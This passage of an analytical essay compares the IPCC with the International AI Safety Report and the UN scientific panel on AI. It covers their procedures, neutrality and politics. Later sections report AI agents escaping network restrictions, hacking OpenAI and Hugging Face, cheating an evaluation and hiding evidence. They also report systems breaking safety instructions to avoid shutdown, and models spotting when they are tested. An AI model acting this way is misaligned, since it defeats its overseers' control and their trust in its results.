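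The survey probably included too many educated people, because the researchers ran it online almost everywhere and offered it only in English or French in several African countries and India. They also asked only about scientists and advocacy in general. Someone who likes the idea of scientists advocating policies may feel differently on hearing one advocate a higher fuel tax.

### From one scientist to an assessment

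Advocacy could be either safer or riskier in an IPCC report than in a Facebook post. The report has hundreds of authors and the approval of governments, so its recommendation might have more authority than Dr Wilson's. But if readers disliked the recommendation, they might blame the whole field and not just one man. Wilson's readers also saw his post only once, with nobody attacking it, whereas the IPCC's critics would quote a recommendation for years, as they did the 2035 date.

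The IPCC's main audience is its member governments, not the public. In Berlin, those governments fought over graphs that didn't recommend any policy. A government can trust the scientists completely and still refuse to approve a sentence that would cost it money. So even if experiments proved that the public doesn't mind advocacy, the IPCC could still need its rule to keep governments participating. That is a better argument for the rule than public trust, though it gives individual scientists no reason to avoid advocacy.

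### Trust in AI scientists

Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, but their views of AI scientists are less divided by politics. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a national panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. They asked 13 questions about each kind of scientist and scored the answers from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

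| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all 13 questions | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Fourteen years after the emails, climate scientists scored about the same as scientists in general, so the scandal does not seem to have left them with a lasting disadvantage on average. But the gap between liberals and conservatives was far larger for climate scientists, and ideology explained 31 per cent of the variation in views of them, compared with 2 per cent for AI scientists. The scores for AI scientists hardly changed between February 2024 and February 2025, even though more people were using AI.

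Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found a similar lack of division over the risks, with 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thinking AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed, however, over whether to trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. On average, respondents wanted 57 per cent of future debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. That gives scientific assessments a large role in the debate, but not the final decision.

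None of this measures trust in an assessment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023-2024* (2024) asked about "scientists working on artificial intelligence". Many people probably pictured the engineers who build AI systems, and the low marks they gave on unintended consequences may reflect their opinion of the companies. They might welcome an independent panel that examines those companies, or an expert who publicly warns about the technology, as Yoshua Bengio does. They might also see the panel's members as more of the same people. If party views on AI are still unsettled, an assessment has a chance to win readers on both sides, which climate scientists in the United States no longer have. It could lose that chance by making a recommendation that pleased only one side.

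## The International AI Safety Report

The assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs began as an attempt to create an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI body on the IPCC's model. That month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also cited the IPCC when he proposed a panel of experts nominated by governments. He took the idea to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to develop an independent report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to produce it.

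When the UK government announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, it said they were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. The report resembles the IPCC mostly in its aims. The IPCC belongs to its member governments, which elect its leaders and approve its summaries. Bengio, who chairs the AI report, decides what goes into it. The British government's AI Security Institute hosts his staff, and a panel of government nominees can only advise. Britain has promised to keep supplying the staff until the countries involved agree on a permanent international host.

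The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested something between the two. An advisory council could change the wording of an annual report by a two-thirds majority, and members who disagreed could add footnotes. In Berlin in 2014, about 15 of the 107 countries present got the income graphs deleted by withholding their consent. Under a two-thirds rule, they would have needed 72 votes to delete them. But a two-thirds majority could still remove a finding it disliked, which no group of governments can do to Bengio's report.

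### The editions so far

The original plan was to publish one report in two stages during 2024. The interim version came out in May 2024, for a summit in Seoul, and the full version in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition on 3 February 2026, for a summit in India. Bengio can publish in time for a summit without anyone's consent, whereas the IPCC's governments have argued since January 2024 over whether to finish their next assessment in time for a climate summit.

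Two shorter updates came out between the two editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report. No later edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

The 2026 edition has about 200 pages and 1,451 references, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into three groups:

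- Malicious use includes fraud with fake voices or images, cyberattacks, and help with making biological weapons.
- Malfunctions range from invented facts to a "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use, such as the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues reason that these risks are the least understood scientifically, and that the UN Panel can cover the broader effects. That is sensible, but a choice of subject can favour a policy just as a choice of graph can. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn a lot about biological weapons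 and little about biased hiring software. The 2026 edition does state its narrower scope at the start, as the Dutch agency had wanted the IPCC to do with its lists of worst impacts.

### A chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for producing the report. It gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The IPCC's chair has nothing like this power.

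The document was written for the first report only and calls for a review before any later one. The UK government hosts it on its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, and the page's last update, in July 2025, recorded only a new list of panel members. It is therefore unclear which rules governed the 2026 edition, although Bengio and colleagues describe much the same process.

Governments nominate the IPCC's authors, and its Bureau balances them by region and viewpoint. Bengio appoints the AI report's writers, with advice from the secretariat. The 2026 report had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and about 30 others, nearly all at universities and research groups in North America and Europe. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The senior advisers are more varied and include scientists from Brazil, Chile and China.

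The contributors differ more in opinion than in location. The advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Sayash Kapoor, who shares Narayanan's view, is one of the writers. Bengio evidently did not pick only allies, but the principles leave it to him, as chair, to judge whether the team has "a breadth of views". In 2025 the US energy secretary chose five dissenters to assess climate science, which shows the risk of letting one person pick a report's authors.

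### Advice without approval

Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, as can the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Nominees include academics, civil servants and, from Japan, a senior executive of Sony. Under the 2024 procedures, the panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The 2026 edition describes its role as "technical feedback only". If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

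Governments therefore cannot remove material from this report, as several did from the IPCC's summary in Berlin. But no government has committed itself to any of its findings, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer to that effect. A minister can dismiss it as the opinion of foreign academics, which is harder to do with an IPCC summary that the minister's own delegates approved.

Publicity for the report blurs this difference. The press release for the November 2025 update described the project as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". In 2026 the backers were 29 countries and three organisations, and the procedures require them only to nominate someone. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listing the panel's members says that they will "share and promote" the findings at home, so the authorities might feel some obligation to read them, but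 that is far weaker than line-by-line approval.

The interim report's contents page lists a section called "Differing views", but the 2026 edition's does not. Perhaps nobody on the panel objected strongly enough, or members got the changes they wanted. Either would be a good sign, but readers can't tell which happened. Writers and advisers have no right under the procedures to record their disagreement with the chair.

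### Review, sources and corrections

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from campaign groups, research institutes and industry. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

IPCC authors must document a response to every review comment, and Review Editors check that they have dealt with the serious ones. The AI report's procedures require neither. The IPCC's 2007 report still included the 2035 glacier date, but the documented comments later allowed the InterAcademy Council to find out that reviewers had questioned it. If an AI company persuaded the AI report's writers to soften a sentence, an outsider would have no such record to consult.

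The UK government's page on the 2025 edition says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also says industry leaders gave valuable input, which the chair and writers included where needed. These statements can't both be literally true. The government presumably means that companies and officials could not insist on changes, which is a more modest and more believable claim.

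The procedures allow some sources that are not peer-reviewed, because the field moves so fast, and call for "only high-quality sources" without defining quality. Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose products the report assesses. The 2026 edition marks references to company sources with an asterisk, including 13 of the 22 in its table of ways to reduce risk. This label is useful. The IPCC dropped a comparable one for sources without peer review in 2011.

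The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it was about two months behind the research when it came out. The IPCC's 2007 assessment was more than a year behind. The shorter delay is probably the biggest advantage of doing without government approval and a formal second round of review.

The report treats uncertainty more loosely than the IPCC does. Its executive summary uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without numbers, and the 2024 procedures do not ask for a fixed scale. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a reader can't tell whether they mean 60 per cent or 95. They also write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. That is honest, but no outcome could prove it wrong, and the InterAcademy Council had criticised the IPCC for attaching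 high confidence to statements of that kind. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this by including four OECD scenarios and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events.

The principles commit the report to openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition gives each contributor's employer, and the interim report noted that one adviser, Pascale Fung, had contributed before she took a job at Meta. But academics can also hold shares in AI companies or advise them for a fee. The list of contributors does not cover this, and the table of contents shows no section on interests. The IPCC collects fuller declarations every year but keeps them confidential, so its readers learn little more.

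The AI report's procedures include no way to report or correct an error, and neither did the IPCC's before 2011. The government's panel list of July 2025 gives South Korea's nominee, a professor at Seoul National University, the job title of Nigeria's nominee. That mistake is harmless, but the IPCC's 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers may also have begun as a copying mistake. The writers can drop a wrong claim from the next yearly edition, but nothing obliges them to tell readers of the old one that it was wrong.

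### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts early, it may bring in rules that do no good, or do harm, and are hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, although they had not shown that the models would do so.

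The threshold from Rudner's argument, F / (F + M), shows why this was reasonable, where F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from ignoring a true one. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them is $10 billion. Adding the safeguards is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1 per cent. No test could show that the probability is lower than that, so a careful company would add them without any proof of danger. If the only option were to cancel the model at a cost of $5 billion, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and the company would need much better evidence. How long to wait for evidence therefore depends on the price of the measure as well as on the science.

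Some companies try to escape the dilemma with "if-then commitments", which set out in advance what they will do if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. That way, nobody has to argue about the right response after an alarming result. But the commitments work only if the tests detect the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed as a result.

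The phrase "evidence dilemma" covers both the mistake of acting too early and the mistake of waiting too long, so it is fairer than a simple call for precaution. The executive summary's wording is less balanced. Acting too early leads to "ineffective interventions", while waiting leads to "potentially serious negative impacts", and most people would prefer a useless rule to a serious harm. The summary mentions AI's benefits to medicine and research, but not that early rules might delay them. The dispute is about how much evidence is enough, since hardly anyone demands conclusive evidence before a government acts. The answer depends on values, which the report leaves to its readers.

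### Does the report recommend anything?

The 2024 principles said that reports would be "neutral on policy issues" and make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition makes the weaker commitment that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", and its statement on independence does not use the word "neutral". The IPCC's 2024 fact sheet also left out that word. "Specific" leaves room for general advice, and the discussion of safeguards is the best place to check whether the report gives any.

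Someone who opposes all regulation of AI could accept the finding that "AI systems can be made more robust by layering multiple safeguards", but it is vague. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each stop 80 per cent of attempts at misuse. If they fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of attempts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail on the same attempts, 20 per cent get through and the extra layers add nothing. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between, since a user who disguises a request well may get past several of them at once. Bengio and colleagues do specify independent layers, and they acknowledge limited evidence of how well risk management works in practice.

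The statement that "risks must be effectively managed" to realise AI's full potential has the form of a conditional, like the sentence about 2°C that begins "if the aim is". But few people would say they don't want AI to reach its full potential, so in practice the statement tells readers that somebody has to manage the risks, without specifying who or how. It is a vague prescription, like the "something needs to be done" that Havstad and Brown found in the IPCC's work.

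The International AI Safety Report says that measures to build resilience "include strengthening critical infrastructure", developing tools to detect AI-generated content and preparing institutions for new threats. Grammatically this is only a list, but it follows a statement that resilience plays an important role, and it gives no costs and no reason for a government to decide against any of the measures. An honest broker in Pielke's sense would have included both.

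Some readers took the report to be giving advice. A headline from IISD, a research institute that works on sustainable development, said that the report "recommends solutions", and the article said that it "calls for" strengthening infrastructure, which the report had only listed as an example. In Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* described the report as proposing safeguards against cyberattacks, though the article also mentioned the difficulty of restricting harmful uses without slowing defensive work. The journalists overstated the case, but the mistake was easy to make, because a summary that names a danger and then lists measures against it will look like a set of recommendations unless it also says what is wrong with the measures.

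The table of ways to reduce risk has a less obvious slant. It describes nine approaches, including company policies on acceptable use, continuous monitoring, and "red lines" that prohibit certain capabilities or uses. Only the entry on red lines includes any limitations: they are difficult to agree on and to enforce. The entries on what companies already do include none, although the surrounding text points out weaknesses in risk management generally. Bengio and colleagues call their account of risk management "descriptive", but a description of current practice naturally gives more space to what companies have chosen to do than to what governments might forbid. Some critics made a similar complaint about the IPCC's routes to 2°C, which left out options that the models were not built to include.

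The report's most explicit advice is in its forewords. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the 2026 summit, wrote that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation" and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. As a politician he is entitled to say so, but his advice appears a few pages before a statement that the report makes no recommendations.

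### Bengio as chair and campaigner

In March 2023, before he took the job, Bengio signed an open letter that called on companies to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. He also leads the scientific work of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and co-chairs the UN Panel.

Bengio tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, he said AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Then, speaking as a researcher, he said it was in countries' "rational interest" to reach an international agreement, and compared this with the management of nuclear risks.

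Pachauri had made the same distinction in 2009, when he supported the 350 parts per million goal "as a human being" but not as the IPCC's chair. Bengio faces the same difficulty, because the interviewer had come to him because of the report, and many readers will remember only that its chair wants a treaty. After the glacier affair, the IPCC adopted a strategy under which its leaders are to avoid statements that sound like advocacy. The AI report's procedures do not specify who speaks for it or how.

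In China Daily, Clare was more cautious about what policymakers should do. He said that, whatever their views on policy, a priority was to understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in", advice that governments would be unlikely to oppose.

Bengio's views on the danger itself are also contested. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computer science with him and Hinton, has dismissed as nonsense the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Someone who agrees with LeCun could object to Bengio's role as Pielke objected to Jim Skea's speech in Baku, because even if each statement is accurate, a chair chooses which ones to stress. As co-chair of the UN Panel, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This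 is true, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is safe, and LeCun could say just as truthfully that nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Under the IPCC's rules, a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest unless the person has something to gain from it. Bengio's research organisation might find it easier to raise money if governments took the dangers of AI more seriously. That is a professional interest, like the one Pachauri had through his institute in Delhi, and it should be declared even though nobody has suggested it has influenced the report.

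The best evidence in Bengio's favour is the 2026 edition's statement that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, the danger that worries him most. He had the authority to cut that sentence, and a chair who wanted to frighten people would have done so.

The weakness is the chair's authority over the text. The interim report's disclaimer says that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", although the procedures gave him the final decision on every word. The 2026 edition says "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate. The claim that the chair's opinions don't matter would be more credible if somebody else, perhaps a vice-chair known to disagree with him, also had to approve the final text.

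### The United States stays out

The US Department of Commerce had an official on the panel for the interim report, and another was still listed in July 2025. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated members. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

The department did not explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether it objected to something in the text. The refusal does fit a pattern of opposition to international bodies. The White House had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC less than a month earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reported that President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Bengio's report proposes no such scheme, but a government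 that dislikes international bodies on principle may not make that distinction.

The American refusal did less damage than it would have done at the IPCC, where one determined government can hold up a summary. The writers did not have to delete anything to keep American support. Many of the writers work at American universities, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. But the report did lose political weight. Most of the leading developers are American, and the government with the most power over them can now ignore the findings without contradicting anything it has endorsed.

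### How far the climate comparison holds

AI changes much faster than the climate, so the report can go out of date before anyone has acted on it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. In September Australia's prime minister announced that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety, which called it the first known case of its kind. The attack may not have met the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control, so it does not refute the report. But a minister reading the report in October would want to know whether Bengio and colleagues would still write that sentence.

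The International AI Safety Report has already used shorter updates to stay current, but these leave less time for review. Even the IPCC's slow process let through the mistaken 2035 glacier date, and a team working in weeks will presumably make more mistakes. This is another reason to have a procedure for correcting them.

A second difficulty is that experts agree less about AI than about climate change. By 2013 climate scientists largely agreed that people had caused most of the recent warming. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024), describes research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and notes that its writers still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Some experts thought that a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible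 or likely. The 2026 edition describes strong evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for others it has to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

This is a good reason not to use the IPCC's reputation to promote the report, but only a weak argument against writing it. Governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not experts agree, and a fair account of the disagreement is more useful to them than the opinion of whichever expert they happen to have met. Bengio's writers could rate the level of agreement on each finding, as the IPCC does, without claiming a consensus.

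The companies' control of the evidence is harder to get around. Russell's panel rebuilt CRU's temperature record in less than two days because the station readings were public. Outsiders cannot repeat a test that a company ran on an unreleased model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and much of the report's evidence on real cyberattacks comes from the companies' own security analyses. A company that finds something alarming can choose not to publish it, and may then look safer than a company that discloses its findings.

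AI companies could test one another's models for risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to do so this year, according to a report in The Information that the Center for AI Safety cites. But an assessment that does no research of its own can't require them to. The IPCC could call for new studies before its report on 1.5°C because universities were able to carry them out. A similar call for studies of unreleased AI models would achieve little without the companies' permission.

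The last objection is that bodies like the IPCC tend to understate danger, as it may have done with sea-level rise in 2007, because cautious wording is the easiest to agree on. Bengio's report should be less prone to this, since governments don't approve the text and he can overrule the panel as chair. But it is more at risk of overstating danger, because he is known to be concerned about the risks and the report covers only the newest and most uncertain dangers.

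The report's text seems fairly careful in its figures on computer programming. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says that they can complete some tasks that would take "multiple hours". Both can be true, because a system that nearly always succeeds at short tasks may sometimes succeed at much longer ones. But the press release leaves out the word "reliably" and gives the more dramatic figure, and many journalists probably read it first.

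## The UN scientific panel on AI

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to emerging risks and left AI's broader effects to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments have a larger role in the UN Panel than in Bengio's report because they negotiated the Panel's mandate and voted on its members, but they have no say over what it publishes.

### How governments set it up

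In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a group of experts to advise him on AI. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the "direct product" of one of the group's recommendations. In September 2024 governments agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as part of the Global Digital Compact. They took almost another year to settle the terms.

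Those terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Governments asked 40 experts, serving "in their personal capacity", for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Like the IPCC, the Panel assesses existing research. It can also publish thematic briefs when it sees a need. The "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" wording was already in a June draft by the United Nations (2025). Negotiators later added a reference to balanced geographic representation but did not change that wording, so it probably caused little argument.

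The resolution does not contain the word "neutral", which the IPCC's Principles apply to IPCC reports. On paper, this makes the Panel's rule easier to keep. The Panel must not tell governments what to do, but nothing requires it to treat every policy equally. In its first report, the Panel went further than the resolution and described its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", though the resolution contains neither term.

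Governments also limited the Panel to non-military AI, so it can't assess autonomous weapons. This boundary is awkward because companies sell much the same technology to hospitals and armies, and an AI agent that can break into a company's network could presumably break into a defence ministry's.

### Forty members and one vote

Guterres had to hold an open call, choose 40 people for their expertise, and balance them by region and gender. The resolution allowed no UN staff and no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, more than 2,600 people applied, and two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members later elected Bengio and Maria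 Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs, since the resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States requested one on the appointment of the panel's members on 12 February. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

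The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The Panel has no power to regulate, so this argument applies better to what might follow it than to the Panel itself. The United States also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. That objection is stronger, because UN officials cut 2,600 candidates to 40 and governments had eight days to consider the list before accepting or rejecting it as a whole.

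Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. He could not vote against one person, so Ukraine abstained. Candidates must declare their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep the declarations up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

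### What governments can and cannot change

Governments have the most power over the UN's AI panel before its work starts, whereas in the IPCC they have the most power at the end of the process, when they approve the summary.

| | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | Governments nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people, and the General Assembly votes on the list |
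| Setting the procedures | All member governments, by consensus | Not settled in the resolution |
| Approving the findings | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | The Panel's members alone |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | One year |
| Future of the body | No fixed end | The General Assembly may decide whether to continue its mandate in its 2027–28 session |

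The findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Governments therefore cannot delete a graph the way several did in Berlin. But voting to appoint scientists does not commit a government to what they later write, so the Panel's findings have no more government endorsement than those of Bengio's other report.

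Governments kept some influence over the Panel's future. They may reconsider its mandate when they review the Global Digital Compact, and the members' terms end in February 2029. The UN supports the Panel only from existing resources, so the Panel also depends on donations, which donors must disclose. A government that dislikes a finding can't change it, but it can stop donating or vote to close the Panel. This power is cruder than line-by-line approval, and members who want the Panel to survive might keep it in mind as they write.

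Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments alone.

### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven areas, from AI research itself to human rights and child safety. Its main findings are about speed and concentration:

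- More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but far fewer of them are in poorer countries.
- The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.
- Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and most governments lack the expertise to assess them.
- In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
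- Researchers have linked chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

The Panel also described benefits of AI. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has more than 3 million users, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier.

The pace of progress in AI agents, systems that can plan and act on their own, is uncertain. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every four months, a system that can do tasks that take a programmer one eight-hour day could do 64-hour tasks, or eight working days of work, a year later. If it doubles every seven months, the same system could do tasks of about 26 hours, or just over three working days. Both results fit the Panel's forecast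 that agents will "soon" do tasks that take people "days or weeks", but the difference matters to a government planning for job losses.

The Panel says its job is to record both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but it is vague about its own disagreements. Its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. This is honest, since 40 people from so many countries and disciplines would hardly agree on everything, but readers can't tell whether the dissenters disputed a minor statistic or the warning about catastrophic outcomes. The executive summary uses "may" and "likely" without a scale to define them. A separate chapter covers evidence gaps, the limits of the Panel's mandate and its next steps, but it is only about two pages long.

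Besides military AI, the Panel left out most narrow systems, which do a single task such as reading scans, to concentrate on general-purpose models. It says it chose "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks and did not try to cover them all. More importantly, its version of the evidence dilemma omits the risk that governments might act too early on weak evidence. The Panel warns only that evidence may arrive too late for governments to act, while Bengio and colleagues include both risks in their report.

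### Advice without the word "should"

Bengio's statement at the launch comes close to explaining why the Panel makes no recommendations. "To act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems," he said, according to Xinhua. On this view, the Panel supplies the understanding and governments decide what to do with it. Ressa was less restrained, saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". That is more a judgement about companies and markets than a scientific finding. Though it contains no recommendation, few people who accepted it would want governments to leave AI companies alone.

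In the executive summary, the Panel similarly writes that realising AI's benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", and that closing the gaps it has found requires "sustained investment" in governments' capacity. These are conditional statements, like the one about emissions and 2°C, and nearly everyone shares the aim. But a poor country could spend the money on clinics instead. The summary omits the case for spending less, which an honest broker would include.

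In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil argues that the Panel takes for granted that poorer countries should adopt AI quickly, although they would have to rely on the same few companies whose power the Panel worries about. He also rejects the Panel's claim to be non-political, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk depends on political assumptions. The Panel defines a "balanced" analysis as one without undue optimism or pessimism, but McNeil is right that this doesn't answer his objection, since a report could meet that definition and still assume that every country wants more AI. He may overstate how far the Panel promotes adoption, though, since it also writes that access to AI tools alone does not bring equal benefit.

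Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, made the report sound more certain than it is when he said in a UN release that its findings were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel had reviewed other people's research without independently verifying it. It had also called the report preliminary and committed to revising it. Gill's office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so readers could easily have mistaken his description for the Panel's.

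### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief covered an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

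The Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and wider research. It used the incident to distinguish two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and a more capable system will usually do better. A misaligned system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want, and greater capability can make the problem worse by helping the system reach that goal. The Panel classed the incident as misalignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as saying that the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

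Training can produce such goals because developers reward a system for a score that only stands in for what they want. The system may raise the score without doing the task (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Bengio said loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

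The Panel distinguished what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it also did not take that uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable. This is close to Betz's recommendation to make claims weak enough for the evidence to support.

The Panel's definition of loss of control is less helpful. It covers situations in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, whereas in February Bengio and colleagues had reserved the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, so the incident doesn't meet the February definition, but it might have met the Panel's September one while it lasted. Someone who reads in the February report that AI "cannot yet" cause a loss of control, and in the September report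 that the risk factors for it have "come together", could overestimate how much AI changed in those seven months, because the difference is partly due to the definition.

### From options to a call for safeguards

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, explains that the Panel meant to stay within its mandate by describing how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk and leaving governments to choose. The press release gave incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as examples. UN News covered the story the same day, and Global Issues republished it as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Newspapers followed, including India's Hindustan Times with *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

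| Where the words appeared | Wording | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel's web page | "Rather than issuing recommendations", the brief reviews "possible options for decision-makers" | The Panel's |
| The brief, as quoted by Common Dreams | The incident illustrates why several layers of safeguards "need to be combined" | The Panel's |
| The press release | "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" | Those of one member, Qinghua Lu |
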